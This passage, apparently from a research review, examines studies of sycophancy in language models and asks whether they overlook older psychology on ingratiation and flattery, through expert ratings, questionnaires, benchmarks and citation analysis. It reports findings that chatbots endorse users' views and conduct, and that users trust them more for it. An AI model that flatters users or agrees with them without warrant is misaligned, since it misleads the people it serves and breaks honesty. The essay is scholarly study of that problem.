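| Opinions, values and interpretations | 30 | 16 | Opinion conformity |
| The user's character, ability or work | 12 | 1 | Flattery and other forms of ingratiation |
| The user's emotions | 11 | 5 | Face and politeness |

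The older research in the last column belongs to different traditions. Asch's participants, for example, had no obvious favour to win from the group. "Sycophancy" has no single older equivalent. A target list should therefore name separate works for each behaviour, and anyone counting citations should not fault a paper on factual errors for ignoring research on compliments.

Gemini was the least sycophantic model on ELEPHANT but the most sycophantic on SycEval, which tests whether models give way when a user disputes a fact. This reversal suggests that the two benchmarks measure different tendencies, but it is only rough evidence because a model's rank also depends on which other models a benchmark includes.

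Ye and colleagues also cite an experiment on the internal workings of language models, in which researchers could increase or reduce agreement and praise separately. This suggests that different processes produce them, so Jones's grouping of compliments with agreement may not describe how models work, even if it is right for people.

Ye and colleagues asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic) to see whether researchers share a definition of sycophancy. Of these experts, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems. They rated unwarranted praise 1.74 on average and deferential language only 0.21. Among responses to the user as a person, explicit behaviours averaged 1.15 and implicit ones 0.14. Among responses to the user's position, explicit and implicit behaviours received similar ratings.

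These averages hide a lot of disagreement. Reliability, which would be 1 if ratings reflected only real differences between behaviours, was 0.184 for a single expert. For the average of all 106, it was 0.960. The second figure doesn't mean that the experts agreed. When *k* raters have an individual reliability of *r*, the reliability of their average is:

*k r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) *r*)

With *k* = 106 and *r* = 0.184, this is 19.5 / 20.3, or 0.96. Averaging over many people cancels out their differences, so the group can rank the behaviours consistently even though any two members may disagree about what counts as sycophancy. Forty-seven of the 106 experts had written papers in the review, so even people who publish on the subject do not share a precise definition.

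The review is therefore good evidence of a jingle problem, where one name covers several things. It provides little evidence about the jangle problem, where one thing has several names, because Ye and colleagues included only papers that use the word "sycophancy". According to *Beyond redundancy*, psychologists have paid less attention to jingle fallacies than to jangle fallacies, partly because standard statistical tests are better at detecting duplicates. People looking for forgotten predecessors may also overlook jingle problems and group papers under an older term when they don't belong together.

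### A questionnaire that starts from the dictionary

Rehani and colleagues built the Social Sycophancy Scale, from March 2026, without an older measure to compare it with. They saw themes of servility, gain for oneself, deference to authority and insincerity in the dictionary definitions they used. They then wrote 30 items covering nine possible aspects of sycophancy. In three studies, a total of 877 participants read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rated the chatbot on the items. The researchers used statistics and their own judgment to reduce the list to eight items.

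The final eight items form three groups: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. They leave out much of the dictionary meaning of sycophancy. Personal gain was not among the nine aspects, the researchers dropped the items on sincerity because they caused statistical problems, and none of the final items concerns authority.

The paper's reference list contains no questionnaire on ingratiation, although Kamalesh Kumar and Michael Beyerlein had published one in 1991. The closest work Rehani and colleagues cite is a 2010 study of insincere flattery by Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta, which they mention in their discussion of limitations. In Kumar and Beyerlein's questionnaire, employees report how often they use four kinds of tactic on their supervisors. The table lists the eight items beside those tactics. "A" is the user, and "(R)" marks reverse-scored items.

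| Social Sycophancy Scale | Closest part of the 1991 questionnaire |
|---|---|
| "Supported A's viewpoint"; "Disagreed with A's points" (R); "Questioned A's assumptions" (R) | Agreeing with the supervisor's opinions |
| "Showed excessive flattery" | Praising the supervisor |
| "Appeared eager to please A"; "Prioritized getting in A's good graces" | No single tactic, but the purpose behind all four |
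| "Was enthusiastic about the conversation"; "Appeared excited to engage with A" | None |
| None | Doing favours; presenting oneself favourably |

The match is closest for agreement and praise, the two tactics that Jones had linked. Participants in Rehani and colleagues' studies also tended to see them together, with scores for agreement and obsequiousness correlating at 0.61 in the second study and 0.49 in the third. This supports Jones less than it appears to. The researchers had instructed one version of the chatbot to be agreeable and flattering and the other to challenge the user, so the two behaviours varied together by design.

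Excitement has no counterpart in the 1991 questionnaire. Participants trusted a chatbot more if they rated it as excited (correlations of 0.24 and 0.25) but less if they rated it as obsequious (−0.26 and −0.34). This may mean that the new scale measures something that workplace research missed, or that excitement isn't part of sycophancy. Rehani and colleagues suspect that it is the least necessary of the three.

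The questionnaires also have different respondents. Kumar and Beyerlein ask flatterers, who know why they agreed with their boss. Rehani and colleagues have to ask onlookers, because a chatbot's account of its motives would be poor evidence. So they cannot simply reuse the older items, although the older list of tactics could have helped them decide what to include.

They also suggest that onlookers may notice sycophancy more readily than the person receiving it, and recommend research on the difference. Roos Vonk had tested a similar idea in 2002, and found that people who were flattered judged the flatterer more favourably than observers did.

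To test whether two questionnaires measure the same thing, Blötner (2025), in *Extending Lawson and Robins’ (2021) guideline*, recommends comparing how strongly each correlates with other measures. Comparing the items by eye cannot settle the question. Researchers could adapt an ingratiation questionnaire for onlookers and have participants use it and the Social Sycophancy Scale to rate the same chatbot conversations. If the two scores correlated strongly with each other and had similar correlations with trust, empathy and liking, the Social Sycophancy Scale would mostly be measuring ingratiation under a new name.

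### The case for "complacency"

In *Complacent, Not Sycophantic*, Germani and Spitale (2026) argue that "sycophancy" is the wrong word for safety researchers to use. They prefer "complacency", by which they mean a tendency to go along with users' claims without questioning them. "Sycophant", they write, has always meant a person who acts for a purpose, whether an Athenian informer or a modern flatterer. Language models have no interests to advance, so calling them sycophantic suggests a motive that isn't there. It may also lead people to blame the model instead of the developers who chose what to reward.

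The objection supports one part of the comparison above, because if models have no motives, ingratiation is a poor match for sycophancy in what the actor gains, however similar the behaviour looks. But many researchers have already dropped motive from their definitions. Ye and colleagues, for example, use "sycophancy" for a pattern in what models write and make no claim about intent. The objection therefore applies more to the word's connotations than to how researchers measure the behaviour.

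Germani and Spitale propose to measure complacency by how often a model accepts false premises, how much the user's framing changes its answers, and how often it offers corrections unasked. Tests of sycophancy already cover much of this, so the new term could give the same measurements two names. The term also fits some behaviours badly, because complacency suggests letting an error stand, while a chatbot that calls an ordinary essay brilliant is actively giving false praise.

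"Complacency" also has an established meaning in human factors research. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh studied "automation-induced complacency", in which people who rely on an automated system fail to monitor it closely enough. Germani and Spitale take their definition from a dictionary and the word's Latin roots, and do not cite this research. If other researchers adopt their term, a search for "complacency" will return papers on operators who trust a machine too much alongside papers on chatbots that agree with users too readily.

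## What a missing citation can and cannot prove

Germani and Spitale may have left out the human factors research on complacency because they had never seen it, or because they thought that studies of people monitoring machines had little to do with chatbots that agree too readily. We would need evidence from outside the reference list to tell which.

### Why authors leave a work out

Authors can omit an earlier work for at least five reasons.

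| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| They did not know the work | They say so in an interview, and none of their drafts or other papers cites it | One of their drafts or earlier papers cites it |
| They judged it irrelevant | They explained the omission to a reviewer | They rely on a claim that the work tested |
| They knew it through a later review | They cite a review for the same point, and the review cites the work | The review came out before the work did |
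| The idea is too familiar to need a source | Specialists who know the source also leave it out | Specialists still cite the source |
| They left it out on purpose, to seem more original | A reviewer named the work, and they still claimed to be first | They dropped the citation only because they cut the passage it supported |

The sociologist Robert Merton used the phrase "obliteration by incorporation" for ideas that become so familiar that people stop citing their source. Few researchers who use calculus cite Newton or Leibniz. The same may be happening to "nudging", since Williams and colleagues used the word without citing Thaler and Sunstein, whom one of them had cited a year earlier. But some familiar work is still cited, such as Joseph Fleiss's 1971 article, which papers on language models cite for the statistic that bears his name. If psychologists who study ingratiation still cite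 Jones, familiarity is a poor explanation for why a safety paper doesn't.

It is hard to show that researchers left out a source deliberately. In October 2025, Cheng and colleagues posted a preprint of their experiments on personal conflicts. It cites Randall Gordon's 1996 meta-analysis of ingratiation research in a sentence about losing trust in a confidant whose approval turns out to be insincere. The main reference list of the version published in *Science* in 2026 does not include Gordon. A reader of that list alone couldn't tell that Cheng and colleagues knew his review, but the preprint shows that they did. The published version also omits the sentence about the confidant, so they probably dropped the source because they no longer needed it.

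How much a missing citation reveals depends on how reliably informed authors cite the work. As before, let *k* be the share of papers whose authors know the work and *d* the share of those papers that cite it. Among the papers that do not cite it, the share whose authors did not know it is:

(1 − *k*) / (1 − *k d*)

Suppose half of all papers have authors who know a particular older study. If only 20% of those papers cite it, then 56% of the papers that don't cite it have authors who didn't know it, which is barely more than the 50% we would have guessed without looking at any references. If 90% cite it, the figure is 91%. Authors who know a study are more likely to cite it when it tested the same claim than when it would only provide background, so a missing citation is much better evidence of ignorance in the first case.

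One can estimate *d* by finding authors who have cited the work at least once and checking how many of their other relevant papers cite it. This tends to overestimate *d*, because it leaves out people who know the work but never cite it.

### Tracing an indirect path

A paper can also draw on older research through a newer work that cites it. To check for this, a researcher collects the references of each work the paper cites and searches them for the older research. If it is there, the researcher reads the relevant passage in both papers to see whether the same idea appears in each.

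The path from Williams and colleagues' 2024 experiment to Fogg, through Carroll and colleagues' 2023 paper, is a convincing example because both links concern how technology influences people. Gordon's meta-analysis could similarly have led Cheng and colleagues to older experiments on ingratiation, but not to Fogg and Nass's experiment, which was published a year after the meta-analysis.

Indirect citation paths are common, so finding one is not enough. If a paper has 50 references and each has an independent 1% chance of citing a particular older work, the chance of at least one path is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Famous works will be within two steps of most papers on related topics. A count of indirect citations therefore needs a comparison group as much as a count of direct ones does. Databases also miss paths more often than single citations. A database that records 80% of references will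 contain both links of a given two-step path only about 64% of the time.

In medicine, a count of direct citations can miss trials that authors know about through reviews. *Trends of Randomized Clinical Trials Citing Prior Systematic Reviews, 2007-2021* examined 4,003 trials that assigned patients to treatments at random. The share that cited a systematic review, which gathers all the evidence on a question, rose from 35.5% in 2007 and 2008 to 71.8% from 2020 onward. Authors who cite such a review may see no need to cite each trial in it, so a count of citations to individual trials could stay flat while authors' knowledge of the evidence improved. They could also have cited the review without reading it closely, so it matters what they say in the passages that cite it.

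### Conditions for a rediscovery

It is tempting to speak of rediscovery as soon as an older paper on the same subject turns up. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* warns that AI safety and AI ethics researchers may "rediscover" each other's concepts without citing them. But its engagement scores cannot identify a single case. Showing that a particular result is a rediscovery requires evidence on five points:

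- Both papers make the same claim. "People like flattery" is too loose, because very different experiments could support it.
- They tested the claim under comparable conditions, with similar treatments, comparison groups and outcomes.
- The older result appeared early enough, and in a place where a reasonable search on the topic would have found it.
- The newer paper presents its result as new.
- Its authors reached the result independently of the older work.

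If the authors knew the older result and presented theirs as new anyway, they did not rediscover it.

An absent result counts as a missed finding if it bears on a choice or conclusion in the paper, such as the choice of a comparison group or a recommendation to developers. A rediscovery can fail this test, because learning that someone else found the same thing first might change only who gets the credit. A missed finding also need not be a rediscovery, because the older result may concern something the newer paper never tested, and the paper's authors may even have known about it.

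### What three precedents could prove

In medicine, *A systematic examination of the citation of prior research* (Robinson and Goodman, 2011) studied how often reports of clinical trials cite earlier trials of the same treatment. It covered 1,523 trials published between 1963 and 2004, drawn from 227 meta-analyses published in 2004 that each combined the results of at least four trials. According to Science News' *Citation-amnesia paper published*, Robinson and Goodman assumed that authors should have known about any related trial published at least a year before their own.

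Robinson and Goodman found that authors cited fewer than 25% of the earlier trials they could have cited, and that the median number cited was two, however many earlier trials there were. Two citations are 40% of the earlier trials when there are five but only 10% when there are 20, so the percentage can fall as a literature grows even if authors do not change their habits. The raw numbers are low too. Medical Xpress (2011) reports that of the 1,101 trials with at least five predecessors, a quarter cited only one of them and another quarter cited none.

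This study could show that the uncited work was relevant, which an ordinary citation count cannot do. The trials had already been judged similar enough to combine in meta-analyses, and that judgment was not made to criticise anyone's reference list. Research on sycophancy would need a comparable review to establish which experiments on human flattery should be grouped with which experiments on chatbots.

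Robinson and Goodman could not tell from their study why authors left trials out, and they called for research on the reasons. Larger trials were no more likely to be cited than smaller ones, although larger trials usually provide better evidence. This hints that authors either did not know about all the earlier trials or did not pick the most informative ones.

The second precedent comes from the study of social networks. Physicists began to publish on the subject in large numbers in the late 1990s, and some people described it as a "new science". According to the University of California Academic Senate's *In Memoriam*, the sociologist Linton Freeman responded by writing a history of the field. His 2004 book traced it back to the 1930s. *Isolated social networkers*, a Crooked Timber blog post by a social scientist, reproduces a graph from the book that distinguishes physicists from network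 specialists. The blogger complains that much of the physicists' work "completely ignored" decades of social science, but admits that the complaint is "partly" about ego.

A citation count could have shown that the two groups seldom cited each other. Identifying a rediscovery also requires knowing what the older field had already found, which Freeman's history establishes. In 1999, for example, the physicists Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert proposed that as networks grow, well-connected members attract most of the new links. Derek de Solla Price had published a very similar model in 1976 to explain why some scientific papers collect so many citations.

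But a field's history cannot prove what each newcomer had read, and "completely" is too strong for some of them. For example, Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz's 1998 article, which started much of the new interest, cites Stanley Milgram's "small world" study from the 1960s.

The third precedent is the clearest rediscovery of the three. In 1994, the journal *Diabetes Care* published a method by Mary Tai for calculating the area under a curve, which doctors use to summarise a patient's blood sugar over several hours. Tai divided the area between two readings into a rectangle and a triangle. For readings *y*₁ and *y*₂, taken *t* minutes apart, that gives:

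*t y*₁ + ½ *t* (*y*₂ − *y*₁) = ½ *t* (*y*₁ + *y*₂)

The right-hand side is the trapezoidal rule, a centuries-old formula that students learn in introductory calculus. With readings of 5 and 9 taken an hour apart, the left-hand side is 300 + 120 and the right-hand side is 30 × 14, so both equal 420. Other researchers pointed out in letters to the journal that the formula was the trapezoidal rule. Tai replied that she had worked out the method herself in 1981.

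Algebra proves that Tai's method is the trapezoidal rule, so no one has to judge whether the two methods worked under comparable conditions. She also presented the method as new and named it after herself. The only point that depends on her word is that she developed it independently. Counting citations would have been almost useless here. Medical researchers who use the trapezoidal rule rarely cite a source for it, so a missing citation to a calculus textbook would not have distinguished her paper from theirs.

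### Did two sycophancy papers rediscover a 1997 result?

Two findings about people seldom match as exactly as two formulas can. Fogg and Nass found that people like a computer that flatters them, and two later papers make claims that sound similar. Sharma and colleagues found that people tend to prefer responses that match their views. Participants in the *Science* study rated responses that endorsed their conduct as 9% to 15% higher in quality than responses that criticised it. They also trusted the endorsing model more and were more willing to use it again.

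| Condition | Sharma and colleagues, 2023 | Cheng and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Same claim | No | Partly |
| Comparable conditions | No | No |
| Published and findable earlier | Yes | Yes |
| Presented as new | No | No |
| Reached independently | Unknown | Unknown |
| Bears on a choice or conclusion | Weakly | Yes, on one recommendation |

Sharma and colleagues do not make the same claim as the 1997 study, because their result is about agreement and the 1997 result is about praise. Their test closest to flattery asked models to comment on a poem, an argument or a mathematical solution that the user claimed to like or to have written. The models gave more positive feedback in those cases, but no people rated the feedback. The *Science* study is closer because its participants evaluated a machine that had approved of them, though it had approved of their behaviour in a conflict, not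 their performance at a task.

Fogg and Nass compared flattery with generic feedback, so they could measure the effect of flattery relative to a neutral response. The *Science* study compared approval with disapproval. For the live conversations, the researchers instructed one model to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Participants may have liked the first model's approval, disliked the second model's criticism, or both. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison and explain that people often took "neutral" responses as approval. Copying Fogg and Nass's 1997 design would not have solved this problem, because it is easier to give neutral feedback on a game than on a quarrel.

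Sharma and colleagues used existing preference data to estimate how much each of 23 features, such as agreement with the user, affected which response people preferred. An experiment in which the researchers control the praise would provide a different kind of evidence.

Fogg and Nass's article came out in a well-known journal 26 years before the first of these papers, and its title includes the word "sycophants". Nass later repeated the finding in a magazine for computer scientists. At least one team studying how sycophantic chatbots affect trust has built on the experiment, so researchers on this topic can find it and consider it relevant.

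Neither paper claims to have discovered that people like approval. Sharma and colleagues test the hypothesis that flaws in human judgments lead models to become sycophantic, which they credit to Cotra and to Perez and colleagues. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2004 book chapter for their statement that people generally prefer agreement. In their preprint, they described their work as, to the best of their knowledge, the first empirical study of how common social sycophancy is and how it affects users. That claim is about language models that affirm the user, which Fogg and Nass could not have studied. The introduction to the *Science* version does not repeat the claim.

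**Reached independently.** The papers contain only hints about whether their ideas were developed without knowledge of the earlier research. Sharma and colleagues thank a "Micah Caroll" for feedback, presumably the Micah Carroll whose own 2023 paper discusses Fogg's work. So at least one person who commented on their paper probably knew some of this research, but he may not have known Fogg and Nass's flattery experiment or thought to mention it. Cheng and colleagues had clearly found some early research on how people respond to computers, because they cite a dissertation by L. R. Quintanar from 1982, before Fogg and Nass's experiment, on the computer as a "social stimulus". Their supplementary materials have 38 further references, and a citation of Fogg and Nass there would show that they knew of the experiment.

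Fogg and Nass's 1997 result would have changed little in Sharma and colleagues' paper, since they measured preferences directly. It matters more to one of the remedies that Cheng and colleagues suggest. In the preprint, they write that people's preferences may shift once sycophancy becomes visible, much as people lose trust in an insincere confidant. In *Science*, they suggest cues or education that highlight models' sycophantic tendencies. But Fogg and Nass's participants responded well to compliments they knew were unrelated to their performance, which is a reason to doubt that warnings alone would work and to test them first.

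By these conditions, neither paper is a rediscovery. One finding is missing from the *Science* paper, but it affects only a tentative suggestion, not the experimental results. In a related test, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a response came from a person and others that it came from an AI system, although an AI system had written all the responses. The label had no significant effect on how far the response changed people's judgments. But knowing that a machine wrote the approval is different from knowing that the approval is unconditional, and people were told the latter only in the 1997 experiment.

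### Do results from scripted computers apply to language models?

The missed finding matters only if people respond to today's chatbots somewhat as they did to a scripted computer in the 1990s. One reason to think they do is that the 1997 result is about people, who have changed less than computers have. The *Science* study also removes one objection, that old computers sounded mechanical, because whether a response sounded human or machine-like made no significant difference to how it affected participants' judgments of the conflict. But both versions were more fluent and specific to the situation than a scripted computer's messages could be.

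A more important difference is whether users treat the praise as information. Fogg and Nass's participants had no reason to. Participants in the *Science* study often described the sycophantic model as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and in the experiment with human and AI labels, approval had a stronger effect on those who saw its source as more objective. People today may therefore accept a chatbot's approval partly because they think it is a sound judgment. A warning could weaken that effect even if the compliment remained just as pleasant.

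The older evidence is also limited. The 1997 experiment was small, and in a later one, people did not rate a flattering computer especially highly, although it left them calmer. Mishra argued in 2024 that the older research does apply to AI and predicted that "digital sycophants" would reinforce people's beliefs while making them feel good. The *Science* results are consistent with that prediction, but they come from new experiments and do not show how well the older findings apply to AI.

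The 1997 result is a good reason to expect people to like a flattering chatbot, and a weaker reason to expect them to keep liking it after a warning. We can't use it to predict how large either effect will be. It also doesn't help explain why language models flatter, because the 1997 computer followed a script.

### Evidence that could settle more cases

The most direct way to learn what authors knew is to ask them. People may misremember, or claim to know a famous study because they are embarrassed not to. An interviewer can reduce this problem by showing authors a list of titles in which some are invented. If a share *c* of authors claim to know the real study and a share *f* claim to know an invented one, a rough estimate of the share who really know it is:

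(*c* − *f*) / (1 − *f*)

If 30% of interviewees claim to know Fogg and Nass's experiment and 10% claim to know an invented one, an estimated 22% actually know the real one, assuming that 10% of those who don't know it also claim to. The interviewer should then ask those who know the work why they left it out, since the reason can't be found in a reference list.

Documents from before publication do not depend on memory. From a single draft, readers can tell that Gordon disappeared from Cheng and colleagues' main list. Cheng and colleagues also registered their experiments in advance, so anyone can read what they planned to test. Sharma and colleagues' paper appeared at a conference that publishes its peer reviews, so readers can check whether a reviewer mentioned older research and how Sharma and colleagues responded.

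In a larger example, *The citation of relevant systematic reviews and randomised trials* found that 41% of the clinical trial protocols (plans) it examined cited a systematic review or an earlier trial that had informed the design. Researchers often publish a protocol before they have results, so a citation there is better evidence of influence than one in a final report, where they may have added it after finishing the work. Still, the other 59% may have used earlier evidence without citing it.

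In clinical research, a core outcome set is an agreed list of results that every trial of a particular condition should measure. *Citation analysis did not provide a reliable assessment* compared citations of such sets with their use in trials and concluded that citations do not reliably show whether trials adopt them. Researchers can check a trial's outcomes directly, but they have no such simple way to check whether a psychological idea influenced a safety paper.

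Experts who do not know which results a safety paper cited could judge whether an uncited result was relevant. For each paper, experts from both fields would read short descriptions of perhaps 20 older results, with names and dates removed. Some results would come from works the paper cites, some from uncited works on the target list, and some from unrelated research. The experts would say whether each result should have changed a hypothesis, measure or conclusion in the paper, and how. If they rated the uncited results about as useful as the cited ones, and much more useful than the unrelated ones, the paper probably missed relevant research.

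Ideally, the experts would read the paper's introduction and methods before its results. People who know how an experiment turned out tend to overestimate how obvious the outcome was, so an old study that predicted it can seem more important than it would have at the time. The experts could judge whether the old study was relevant, but only interviews or documents could show what the authors knew.

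### Why citations cannot show that products would be safer

Even if a paper clearly missed an earlier finding, that would not show that any chatbot is more harmful as a result. A citation would have made a product safer only if the researchers had acted on the older result and improved their work by doing so, a developer had adopted the improvement, and the resulting product had been better for its users. Reference lists show what researchers cited and sometimes suggest what they knew, but they provide no evidence about any of those steps.

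Those steps may not hold. Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy, because users prefer it and return for more. If they are right, citing the 1997 experiment in every safety paper might not have changed any products. Knowledge of flattery can also increase sycophancy. Fogg and Nass wrote that their findings might matter for the design of interactive technologies, and a company could read the findings as advice to make its product more flattering.

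Testing the causal claim would require an experiment. One could give a summary of the older research to a randomly chosen half of the teams working to reduce sycophancy, and later compare how the two groups' models affect users.
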